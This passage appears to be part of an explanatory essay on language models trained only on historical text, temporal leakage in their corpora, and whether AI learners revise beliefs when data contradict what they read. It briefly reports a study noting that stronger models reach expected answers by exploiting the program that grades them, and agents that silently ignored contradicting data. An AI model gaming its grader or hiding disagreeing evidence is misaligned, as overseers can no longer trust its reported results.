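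Asking a modern model to pretend that the year is 1850 would be much cheaper than training one only on old texts, but a modern model has learned how the dispute ended. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), researchers gave a model with 20 billion parameters pairs of rival theories, such as relativity and the older theory of the aether, and asked which one was the reinterpretation. With the theories' real names, the model was right in 87 per cent of 60 trials. With neutral labels in place of every name, it was right in 48 per cent, about what guessing would give. Relativity was the exception, because its formula identifies it whatever the labels. The model was probably recalling the history of science rather than judging the theories.

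### Modern models in period dress

Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, gave GPT-4o passages from books of 1905–1914 and asked it to continue them in the same style. A program that estimates when a text was written dated most of the continuations to around the present day, and giving GPT-4o twenty examples instead of one didn't help. In a later test, models answered questions about topics people now understand differently, such as beriberi, which many writers then blamed on a fungus. Depending on the model, up to a fifth of the answers contained a disclaimer such as "in 1914, it is not yet known".

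Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a small set of new texts, worked better. Expert readers asked to pick the genuine period passage out of four chose it 56 per cent of the time and the fine-tuned model's version 30 per cent of the time.

MonadGPT, a chatbot from 2023, is an early example of this method. Its maker fine-tuned it on 11,000 early modern texts in English, French and Latin. Futility Closet's *Dressing Old Words New* prints some of its answers. Asked for the planets, it listed Mercury, Venus, Mars, Jupiter, Saturn and the Sun, and added the Moon. These are the seven planets of Ptolemy's astronomy, in which the Earth stood still at the centre. The printed answers are about astronomy rather than medicine, but in one MonadGPT came close to Galen's ideas, writing that the Moon acts on living things through the air and that every plant and creature "hath its proper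 Temperature".

MonadGPT's maker fine-tuned a modern model whose training data almost certainly included the correct list of planets. Fine-tuning changed which answer the model gave. MonadGPT therefore can't show what a learner would conclude from seventeenth-century books alone.

### talkie

The alternative is to pretrain a model from scratch on old text. Underwood and colleagues did this with GPT-1914, a small model with 774 million parameters trained on books published between 1880 and 1914. They put the cost at $1,440. The model imitated the style of the period far better than GPT-4o did, but its passages made less sense.

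The best-known vintage model is talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford released in April 2026 and describe in *Introducing talkie* (2026). It has 13 billion parameters and a training corpus of 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, taken from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and law reports. Its developers chose that cutoff because American copyright on earlier works has expired.

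They also trained a "modern twin", with the same design and amount of computation, on text from the web. The twin did better on standard tests of knowledge, but about half of its lead disappeared when the researchers removed questions that nobody could have answered in 1930. The two models did similarly on core tests of language and arithmetic. Because they differed only in their training text, any remaining gap must come from the content or quality of that text.

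Turning talkie into a chatbot brought in modern influence. A chatbot needs examples of questions and answers, and ready-made sets are modern, so Levine and colleagues made their own from old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopaedias. But they then had Claude Sonnet 4.6, a current model from Anthropic, score talkie's answers, and trained talkie to produce the kind that scored well. They admit that this has an anachronistic influence on its behaviour. After this process, an earlier version answered in bulleted lists.

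The old manuals had a side effect too. In Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, the historian Benjamin Breen reports asking 100 copies of talkie what year it was. The median answer was about 1860. In one reply, talkie named Buchanan as president and predicted that Lincoln would succeed him. Breen thinks that the untuned model learned about the 1920s, and that the etiquette books, one of them from 1859, shifted the chatbot's answers toward the Victorian era. If he is right, talkie could blame cholera on foul air in conversation even though its corpus includes decades of bacteriology. That answer would reflect the decade the question had evoked, and would be weak evidence of how the model weighs the two theories.

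### Temporal leakage

Temporal leakage is text from after the chosen date that slips into a vintage model's training data. A library may have recorded the wrong date for a book, or a modern editor may have added an introduction or footnotes to an old one. Levine and colleagues built a filter that looks for anachronistic phrases and ran it over the whole corpus, but it missed some later text. When asked who was president in 1936, talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed some of his New Deal laws, though it misdated two 1933 laws to 1935. The 13-billion-parameter version also has some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

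Some information about the Second World War had leaked into talkie's training corpus. Yet when someone asked it whether a second world war was coming, it answered that this was unlikely because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away", according to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* (2026). Since a chatbot can give a convincingly ignorant answer about something in its corpus, one outdated reply about miasma would be poor evidence that a model's training texts never mentioned germ theory.

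### TypewriterLM

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tried harder to keep modern text out. Their model, TypewriterLM, was released in June 2026 and has 7.24 billion parameters. It was trained on 54 billion tokens of text written between 1700 and 1913, nearly 98 per cent of which came from one collection of digitised books at Harvard. The researchers removed library stamps, web addresses and publishers' notices, and built the model's token vocabulary from the old text alone.

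For the conversational stage, every answer used to train the chatbot had to come from a document of 1913 or earlier, and could contain only words from the source passage plus a short list of common ones such as "the" and "this". A program discarded any answer that broke this rule. A modern model, Claude Opus, wrote the questions for the first thousand answers, and people checked them for modern knowledge. The researchers then trained a copy of their own 1913 model to write questions, and used it to produce most of a set of about 288,000 question-and-answer pairs. A modern model still judged which pairs were good enough to keep, so some modern influence remained, but modern models wrote none of the answers.

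To test for leakage, Luo and colleagues gave several vintage models descriptions of 1,744 historical events from 1700 to 2025 and asked what each event was and when it happened. A modern Google model could describe and date all of these events correctly, and it also marked the answers. In the table, a strict mark requires correct information about the event and the right year, while a lenient mark requires only the information.

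| Model | Parameters (billions) | Text ends | Earlier events, strict | Earlier events, lenient | Later events, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1.2 | 1875 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 0.34 | 1899 | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-1900 | 3.29 | 1900 | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| TypewriterLM (larger question set) | 7.24 | 1913 | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| talkie (chatbot) | 13 | 1930 | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.9% |

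The low scores in the last column are weak evidence that no later text leaked into the training data, because these models recall little of anything. TypewriterLM could describe only a fifth of the events from its own period. If it recalled leaked events just as readily, then about 3 per cent of the later events (0.6 divided by 20.3) would have left some trace in its corpus. The true figure could be higher, since a model probably learns less from one stray book than from many, or lower, if some of the correct answers were guesses. TimeCapsuleLLM's score of zero is almost no evidence that its corpus is free of leaks.

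Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to a flaw in the library records. For a journal or other series, the main date in the record can be the year it began, so 1960s volumes of a journal founded in 1880 could enter a corpus meant to end in 1913. They add that leaked social values would be harder to detect than leaked events. A leaked theory of disease would also be harder to detect, since a model can learn it without learning any dates.

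### Newer models

Levine and colleagues hoped to release a much larger model, comparable to OpenAI's GPT-3 of 2020, in the summer of 2026. They estimated that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of old text. The larger model doesn't seem to have appeared, and in September *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) still described talkie as one of the largest models of its kind.

The newest vintage models extend the method to other languages. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a model of classical Chinese whose makers used a modern language model to sort books by date. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes a corpus of 3.1 billion words of Polish from before 1918 and two small models trained on it, with 107 million and 349 million parameters. Both Polish models reproduce the period's prejudices. When the researchers gave them a stock newspaper phrase about "the Jewish question" in Galicia, the smaller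 one continued with a hostile stereotype. The larger one wrote in the style of a population study, with invented figures that contradicted each other within three lines. The prompt named the subject, so these samples don't show how often the models would write such things unprompted. But they clearly show a model picking up a false belief from a corpus along with the scholarly style in which people defended it.

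A cutoff also doesn't make a model good at answering questions about its own period. *Chronologic* (2026) tests how well models represent the past. The untuned talkie beat every other model in all categories when scored by how much probability it gave to authentic period answers. But when models had to write their own answers, talkie's chatbot scored 22.6 on questions of historical knowledge, against 98.2 for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash.

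### GPT-1900 and Einstein

Some researchers want to know whether a model trained only on old texts could discover things those texts don't contain. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity by itself, as Einstein did in 1915. The test is appealing because physicists already know the right answer, but the training data can't contain it unless later text was included by mistake.

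Michael Hla tried something similar in a project called Machina Mirabilis. He trained GPT-1900, a model with 3.29 billion parameters, on English text from before 1900, then asked it to explain observations that classical physics had trouble explaining. The model tended to use classical concepts, and this tendency seemed to grow stronger when he trained it further on old physics books. One would expect this from the training loss, because those books explain nearly everything in classical terms. Much the same would have happened to a medical student who had doubts and whose teacher told him to read more Galen.

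Later Hla used reward training, in which a modern model scored GPT-1900's explanations and the training made high-scoring ones more likely. He interprets the results cautiously, with good reason. Suppose a model produces the idea that light comes in packets once in 100 attempts, and each round of training doubles the odds of that idea because the modern model scores it highly. After seven rounds, the idea would appear more than half the time. The old books would have supplied it, but the modern model's knowledge of later physics would have selected it. Luo and colleagues note that GPT-1900's conversational training also used answers that modern models wrote freely.

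Leakage would be a serious problem for Hassabis's test as well. Einstein published his full account of general relativity in 1916 in *Annalen der Physik*, a journal that began in 1799, so a filter that dated journals by their first year would let his paper into the training data. Present models are also far from the kind of reasoning the test requires. Levine and colleagues gave vintage models a few example programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked them to write new ones. The correct solutions were all single lines or small changes to an example. The best was a program to decode a simple cipher, which the model wrote by changing a plus sign to a minus in the encoding program.

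### A test with cholera and the lancet

Nobody seems to have measured vintage models' answers about the causes of cholera or the value of bleeding in a published test. The nearest test used modern models. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) tested them on what earlier versions of medical guidelines had recommended. They were 25 to 54 per cent as accurate on those as on the current versions. This is another reason not to use a modern model as a stand-in for a physician of 1850.

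A test on cholera would be easier than Hassabis's because the model wouldn't have to invent the right theory. Snow published his first essay on cholera in 1849, and in the 1855 edition he suggested that the infecting matter was a cell, according to Memorial University's *John Snow and the London Cholera Outbreak of 1854*. For a model trained on texts through 1855 or later, the test would be whether it gives a minority view more weight than that view's share of the corpus.

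An informative test would need at least three models with the same design, trained on the same number of tokens, but with different cutoffs.

| Text ends | Cholera | Bloodletting |
|---|---|---|
| 1845 | foul air dominant, Snow's theory not yet published | still standard for inflammation, Louis's figures in print |
| 1880 | Snow's and Farr's evidence in print, Koch's bacillus not yet found | rarely used, after a long dispute about why |
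| 1913 | germ theory in the textbooks | mostly abandoned, but still in Osler's textbook for pneumonia |

The researchers would first count how often the passages in each corpus blame air, water or something else. If 5 per cent of the passages in the 1880 corpus blame water, a model that matches its corpus will blame water in about 5 per cent of its answers. By the formula used earlier for patients, about 430 answers from each of two models would usually be enough to tell a rate of 5 per cent from one of 10 per cent. But answers from one model are no more independent than nine authors copying one traveller, because they all come from the same training. So the researchers would also have to train each model several times from different random starting points.

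The researchers would have to ask in the language of the period. Luo and colleagues rewrote a test of common sense in the prose of about 1800, and TypewriterLM's score rose from 36 to 40 per cent, while the score of GPT-2 XL, an older web-trained model, fell from 48 to 41. In *Chronologic*, some modern models did worse than chance because the authentic answers were in an unfamiliar style. A question in modern English might put a vintage model at a similar disadvantage, or make it more likely to draw on any modern passages that had leaked into its training data. The researchers would also need to add up the probabilities of all the ways of blaming water, for the reason Krestnikov found with false algebra.

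Researchers could also show the 1845 model some evidence. One prompt could describe two groups of customers in the same streets, giving Simon's death rates for each epidemic and the change in one company's water source. A second prompt would be identical except that the two groups' death rates stayed equal. If the model blamed water equally often after both prompts, it was only responding to the mention of water. If it blamed water more often after the real figures, it had made some use of the comparison, and the researchers could see whether it changed its view as much as Simon or Farr did. They should also try the prompts with the disease and companies disguised, in case later accounts of Snow had leaked into the training data.

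### What the present models can't settle

No existing model seems suitable for this test. TimeCapsuleLLM, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, has the right kind of cutoff, but it could not correctly identify and date a single event from its own period. The models that can answer questions tolerably well were trained on texts running to 1913 or later, after germ theory was accepted. Ranke-4B has the right design, with several versions trained to different cutoffs, but the earliest cutoff is 1913. Luo and colleagues had only 54 billion tokens for the whole period up to 1913, mostly from the nineteenth century. A corpus ending in 1845 would be much smaller, and the later corpora would have to be cut to the same size.

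If a small model still gave foul air as the cause after being shown Simon's figures, it might be bad at comparing numbers. To help check this, researchers could train a modern twin of the same design on the same amount of web text and give it disguised problems of the same kind. If the twin also failed, the cause would be the model's size rather than the old books.

If a model blamed water for cholera, the researchers would have to rule out leakage of modern text into its training data. Such leaks are probably most common where they would do the most damage, because editors reprint and annotate the writers who turned out to be right. A modern introduction to Snow's book will explain that he was right about water, but hardly anyone has written a new preface to the Board of Health's appendix on wind and ozone.

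Poor scans also harm the evidence. Every page from before 1931 in these corpora was scanned and then converted to text by software. Levine and colleagues found that, for a given amount of computation, models trained on the raw output of ordinary software performed only 30 per cent as well as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70 per cent. Newer software reads better, but sometimes inserts modern facts. Ordinary software does worst on complicated layouts, and Farr, Snow, Louis and Semmelweis all put their best evidence in tables. A vintage model might therefore be trained on readable copies of the miasmatists' arguments but scrambled copies of the figures against them.

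## Whether a learner must test what it reads

Most of the errors in this history ended only after someone looked, measured or counted. A vintage model with a perfect copy of every book printed before 1854 could not have gone door to door in south London to ask who supplied the water. If correcting errors generally requires this kind of checking, a learner that only reads will keep the errors in its books.

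### The argument from history

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton argue from history that a learner must test what it is taught. Both are leading researchers in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a reward. They imagine an agent trained to copy the reasoning and expert answers of an earlier age. It might have explained a physical problem by spirits in things five thousand years ago, by God a thousand years ago, by Newton's mechanics three hundred years ago, and by quantum mechanics fifty years ago. They say people got past each way of thinking by making hypotheses, running experiments and revising their principles. An agent that cannot do this, they write, "no matter how sophisticated, will become an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

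The more recent examples are weaker. Engineers still design bridges with Newton's mechanics, which fails noticeably only at extreme speeds, in very strong gravity or at very small scales. Physicists still use quantum mechanics, so an agent that learned it fifty years ago would have learned something true, as far as anyone knows. Humoral medicine would have been a better example, because its central claim was simply false and an agent trained on the medical books of 1500 would have found it in nearly all of them.

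Silver and Sutton also object to how developers train models after pretraining, when human experts often judge which answers are good. The experts judge an answer without seeing what happens to someone who follows it, so a model can't discover a strategy that they undervalue. Silver and Sutton want "grounded" rewards, which come from measured consequences. For example, a health assistant's reward could combine a user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity.

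A signal from the world corrects an error only if it measures what matters. Benjamin Rush reported that bloodletting slowed the pulse and let patients sleep, so a reward based on those effects might have favored the treatment. Silver and Sutton would also let users' satisfaction adjust the reward, but many of Rush's patients were satisfied, and those who died would have stopped providing data. The number of patients alive after a month would have been a much better reward than their pulse after an hour.

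Learning by trial and error does have one advantage over Rush's method. A program that varies its advice partly at random among many users creates comparison groups, as van Helmont's lots would have. If it also receives every user's outcome, it can learn which advice works without starting from the right theory.

Both men now have a commercial interest in the idea. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that Silver's start-up is valued at $5 billion and is trying to build superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing programs. Sutton has co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continually from their own experience. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he thinks language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence.

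### Transmission and truth

Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), three psychologists at Berkeley, reached a similar conclusion from research on children. In *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, they distinguish mental processes that pass ideas on faithfully from those that find out whether ideas are true. Perception and causal inference belong to the second kind, because new evidence from the world can overturn their results. Faithful copying works the same whether or not the idea is true. The psychologists class language models as a cultural technology, like writing or libraries, that helps people access what others already know.

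Children copy a great deal too, including steps in a procedure that do nothing, and they mostly believe what people tell them until other evidence directly contradicts it. But they also experiment. Yiu and colleagues asked people to draw a circle without a compass, choosing among a ruler, a round-bottomed teapot and a stove. People associate the ruler with a compass, but only the teapot would work. The researchers used many such problems, and also asked which object went best with the usual tool. They gave language models the same questions as text.

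| | Chose the object that goes with the usual tool | Chose the object that would do the job |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 85% | 96% |
| Children aged 3 to 7 | 88% | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 76% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73% | 59% |
| text-davinci-003 | 60% | 9% |

The table supports their claim much better for the older models than for GPT-4. Only 42 children took part, and the gap between them and GPT-4 is less than twice its standard error, so it could be chance. Adults were clearly better than GPT-4. The models are also three years old, and scores were already rising quickly then.

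In another study, children tried blocks on a new machine and worked out which ones made it light up. Language models given the children's observations in words did not work out the rule. Some answered by citing the psychologists' published articles on the machine, relying on testimony about the experiment instead of inferring the rule from the data. Two reinforcement learning programs also did badly, even though they could experiment on the machine.

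Yiu and colleagues say their conclusion applies to systems that learn from text and images, and that reinforcement learning is closer to truth-seeking. By 2026, developers were training most leading models partly by reinforcement learning, so the 2023 argument applies more to pretraining than to the finished systems. Gopnik still thought something was missing from AI that year, when she published an essay called *What Children Can Do and AI Can't*.

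### What a reader can find out

Besides doctrine, a corpus contains case notes, death registers, failed trials and the arguments of people who disagreed, and a careful reader can check these against each other. Galen, for example, wrote about how fast a cut artery drains the body, but he also taught that the liver makes all the blood from food. Readers could have found this conflict in his books, but hardly anyone seems to have noticed it for fourteen centuries.

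Some corrections required only reading. Ruth Gilbert and her colleagues found the danger of putting infants to sleep on their fronts by pooling published studies, and they estimated that anyone could have done this in 1970. Katherine Randall and her colleagues followed citations to find where the 5-micron rule probably came from. Modern researchers found evidence that water spread cholera in tables Farr published in 1852, though the pattern was much easier to find because they already knew the answer.

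Snow and Farr relied heavily on local registrars' death records. A reader with those records and a list of each water company's customers could have made Snow's comparison from documents alone. Nobody had such a list, so Snow had to go from house to house. He knew which missing fact to look for because his theory made it important.

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) mentions a simple program that learned only from how words occur together in the materials science literature. Researchers could extract specialised knowledge of the field from it. This is evidence that reading many papers at once can reveal what no one paper states, but it is weaker evidence that reading can expose errors, because that literature was mostly right.

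The main limit is that a reader can't compare groups that nobody recorded. If every physician in a city bled his pneumonia patients, the city's medical books won't contain the death rate of patients who weren't bled. A reader who reasoned better could have worked out that Rush's figures were worthless, and so that the question was open, but not whether bleeding killed people.

Physicians who handled patients every day did no better, which is the other half of the reply to Silver and Sutton. Galen, Berengario and Rush all had plenty of bodies to look at, but they usually had a way to explain away results that went against them. Physicians with more experience of bloodletting were usually more confident in it, so long experience doesn't guarantee that a false belief will be corrected.

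Reading and experience can both leave a false belief in place by omitting the comparison that would expose it. Someone has to make that comparison, but it doesn't have to be the learner. For example, doctors who gave up miasma theory on other people's word were right to do so.

### Which checks a machine can make

The table lists the check that weighed most against each error. Several of them persuaded few people at first, and bloodletting had mostly declined before anyone made a good count of its results. The last column is a judgement about the systems of late 2026.

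| Error | Check | Can an AI system make it? |
|---|---|---|
| Garlic disables a magnet | Intervention: della Porta smeared one with garlic | Only with a robot or a person to do it, though a few minutes would be enough |
| Humans have Galen's network of arteries under the brain | Looking: Vesalius compared human and animal bodies | Yes, in scans and photographs that people supply |
| The body uses up its blood and makes more from food | Measuring: Harvey estimated the heart's output | It can do the arithmetic, but needs someone's measurements |
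| Bleeding saves most fever patients | Counting with a comparison group | It can analyse records, but a proper trial needs patients, doctors and time |
| Foul air causes cholera | Natural experiment: houses with different water suppliers | Yes, if records show who was exposed |
| Childbed fever comes from the atmosphere | Intervention: Semmelweis made one clinic wash | Only if a hospital agrees to do it |
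| Any acid prevents scurvy | Intervention: guinea pigs on different diets | Only through a laboratory, and it takes weeks |
| Babies should sleep on their fronts | Counting with a comparison group: pooled studies | Yes, once the studies are in print |
| Particles over 5 microns soon fall | Measuring, then tracing the citations | It can trace citations and calculate falling speeds |

A system that can read and run calculations can now check a claim if others have already collected the data. It needs help when the check requires handling a patient, an animal or a magnet. That is a serious restriction, since most of the errors here came from medicine, but the two checks that depended on published studies and citations were among the most delayed.

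### Code, proofs and laboratories

A language model can run a program it wrote and see whether it works. Silver and Sutton count this feedback as an early form of learning from experience. The feedback corrects many errors from reading, because a function that a programmer misremembered in an online forum will fail when the model calls it. But tests cover only what their authors thought of. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, note that stronger models have more ways of reaching the expected answer without doing the work, including exploiting the program that grades them.

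Mathematics has the best feedback, because mathematicians can rewrite an argument as code in Lean, a program that checks every step and rejects any that doesn't follow. AlphaProof, a DeepMind system, started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by people, then generated a hundred million more by trial and error, using a checker of this kind. It reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Even if it had learned bad habits of thought from the human proofs, the checker would have rejected any bad argument.

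Progress since then has been very fast. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, which contains a proof by one of its internal systems that the equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. According to the Czech newspaper e15, in *Špičkový matematik se v noci rozplakal*, about ten thousand cooperating agents found the proof in under four days. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that by the next day independent mathematicians had checked it with several proof checkers and found every step valid.

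Alpöge says he doesn't yet fully understand the proof. The checking therefore doesn't depend on anyone's authority, or even on anyone following the argument, unlike readers' judgments of Galen.

Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* explains that someone still has to check that the formal statement is the problem people meant. When it reported on Alpöge's proof, nobody outside his team had yet announced such a check. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* gives an example of the risk. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean code for OpenAI's September proof did not match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code probably does solve the problem and the paper contains something different. OpenAI says its models may have produced two proofs.

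Proof checkers also don't check whether the starting assumptions are true. If someone gave Lean the assumptions that fevers come from too much blood and that removing the excess cures them, it would accept a proof that bleeding cures fevers. Galen's system was quite logical, and its errors were in its premises.

Proof and experiment also answer different questions in physics. In October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four known forces, has sound mathematical foundations. Five physicists spent about two weeks confirming that the Lean code matched the problem, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. Physicists had trusted the theory for decades because experiments matched its predictions extremely closely. Those experiments couldn't settle whether the theory was consistent,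 which the proof addresses, but they were the only way to test whether it described the world.

In laboratories, AI systems mostly propose ideas for people to test. Zhang and Li mention a team of agents that designed nanobodies (small fragments of antibodies) against the virus that causes COVID-19, and experiments then confirmed the designs. Silver and Sutton expect future agents to operate telescopes and robotic arms themselves. Those agents would still have to wait for cells to grow and animals to fall ill.

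### A thousand proposals

Suppose a system proposes a thousand proofs, of which fifty are right. Barring bugs, a checker will accept exactly those fifty, perhaps within minutes if the proofs are short. The system can then learn from the results and try again the same day.

Suppose the learner proposes a thousand treatments for a fever from which 80 per cent of patients recover anyway. Fifty of the treatments raise recovery to 85 per cent and the rest do nothing. By the formula used earlier for bloodletting, each trial needs about 1,800 patients, so testing all the treatments takes 1.8 million. With an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real benefit, the trials would find about 40 of the 50 good treatments. About 24 of the 950 useless ones would also look beneficial by chance, so more than a third of the apparent successes would be worthless.

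Researchers could reduce the errors by repeating successful trials, but that takes more patients and time. They could also test on cells or animals first, as Holst and Frölich did with guinea pigs, but many drugs that work in animals fail in people. A system that learns medicine by trial and error will therefore get far fewer and noisier results than one that learns mathematics. In Alan Rogers's model, copying is worthwhile when finding out for oneself takes a lot of effort, so even a very capable system will probably keep learning most of its medicine from testimony.

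Verified proofs can also go back into the training data for the next model (e15). Published trials are the equivalent in medicine, but the retracted papers show that a corpus will contain bad trials along with good ones, with nothing like Lean to separate them.

Medicine also has quick checks, which are useful when an effect is large. Lind needed six days to see what oranges did. But checks that take minutes or days will not reveal small or delayed effects, such as a five-point difference in deaths or a poison that works over years.

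### When the data contradict the text

Access to data helps only if the learner changes its beliefs when the data contradict them. Zhang and Li tested this on agents, which are language models that write and run code in a loop to complete a task. They took 18 questions about gene activity in individual cells, each with a real dataset, and made altered versions of the data. One version lacked the evidence for the right answer, and another pointed to a different answer. They confirmed with a statistic chosen in advance that each change had the intended effect.

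| Agent's model | Correct with the original data | Correct with no data | Followed the reversed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% |

The agents could answer most questions from what they had learned in training. When the data supported a different answer, the Claude agents went with the data in 61 per cent of runs and kept the textbook answer in 30 per cent. In one run where Zhang and Li had deleted the gene PECAM1 from the dataset, the agent noticed it was missing and named it anyway.

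It can be reasonable to keep believing a textbook claim after data contradict it. Suppose an agent is 99 per cent sure of a claim, 2 per cent of datasets contain a fault that would make a true claim look false, and a dataset would contradict a false claim 95 per cent of the time. After one contradictory dataset, the claim is still about 68 per cent likely to be true. After a second, independent one, it is only about 4 per cent likely. When Berengario first failed to find Galen's network, he could reasonably blame his own technique, but by the hundredth failure he could not, unless the same fault had spoiled every search.

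This defence doesn't cover most of the agents that kept the textbook answer, because they never mentioned that the data disagreed with it. Zhang and Li also replaced the gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the tasks. Without data, the Claude agents' accuracy fell from 87 per cent with the names to 27 per cent with the codes, about what guessing would give. With the original data, their accuracy hardly changed, so they were able to do the analysis. They followed reversed data in 93 per cent of runs with the codes, compared with 58 per cent with the names. The codes may have removed other clues too, but the simplest explanation is that remembered testimony had made the agents less likely to follow the evidence.

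Haiku, the least knowledgeable model, followed the data most often. With so few models and questions, this could be chance. If the pattern holds up, more knowledgeable models will need more help to keep what they have read from overriding the data, and hiding the names would be an easy way to provide it.

The benchmark gave credit for the original answer whatever the data showed, so an agent that followed the reversed data usually scored lower than one that ignored it. Two language models acting as judges had the same fault until Zhang and Li told them to grade how well the answer followed from the data. A developer who trained agents on scores like these would reward them for recalling a known answer as readily as for analyzing the data.

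Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, ran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS more than 25,000 times to examine how agents reason on tasks in eight areas of science, such as identifying the ions in a solution. In 68 per cent of the records they analysed, the agent did not use some of the evidence it obtained. The agent revised a belief because a result refuted it in only 26 per cent of the records.

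The 26 per cent is hard to interpret, because an agent whose first guess was right had nothing to revise, and because one of the tested models, Sonnet 4.5, also labelled the reasoning steps. But in 53 per cent of the records the agents stated hypotheses without designing a test for them, which is harder to excuse. The tested models are older than the ones Zhang and Li used.

Some researchers make agents record and update their beliefs. The agents in *EvoSCM* (2026) hold several rival causal models, which they test and revise as results arrive. They explained and predicted better than ordinary agents in all three domains tested. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), an agent left to its own planning went from hypotheses to tests to evidence, but never wrote down a belief and updated it. When a procedure required it to do so, its final beliefs separated the supported hypotheses from the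 refuted ones. Its most confident hypotheses seldom failed, either because they were good or because its tests were not strict enough.

Ríos-García and colleagues are more pessimistic about such fixes. They attributed 41.4 per cent of the explained variation in success to the model's reasoning ability and only 1.5 per cent to the software around it. But they tried only two common software designs, and neither seems to have made the agent compare rival hypotheses, so the results may not conflict.

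Models given both text and numbers don't always follow the text. Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026), in *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, gave small downloadable models 16 risk readings and a written summary that implied the opposite forecast. The Qwen3 models generally followed the numbers, even where the text was right, while Llama and Mistral tended to follow the text. Most models also did better when the correct evidence came last in the prompt. A fixed preference for text or numbers would be a poor guide to cholera, because in 1852 Farr had better numerical evidence that foul air caused the disease than anyone had that water did.

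### Where the comparison with physicians fails

A physician acted on what he had read and then saw how the patient fared, but a model in pretraining does neither. It has no memory of cures like those that made Rush more certain. It also has no teachers to defend, and no past treatments to be embarrassed about, as the Edinburgh physicians had after bleeding patients in their youth. It does learn from the writing of people who had these motives. But training penalizes a wrong prediction about a sick person only if the text records what followed.

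The physician also kept what he learned, whereas an agent that discovers in one session that a dataset contradicts the textbook usually loses the discovery when the session ends, because its parameters haven't changed. Silver and Sutton think that agents should instead learn continuously, over months or years. Such agents could accumulate corrections, but also the same kind of misleading experience that physicians did, so they would need comparison groups just as much.

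A system that advised a million patients could detect in days the five-point difference in recovery that would have taken one physician eighteen years to detect, if it learned which advice each patient had followed and who had recovered. But if it gave them all the same advice, it would have no one to compare them with.
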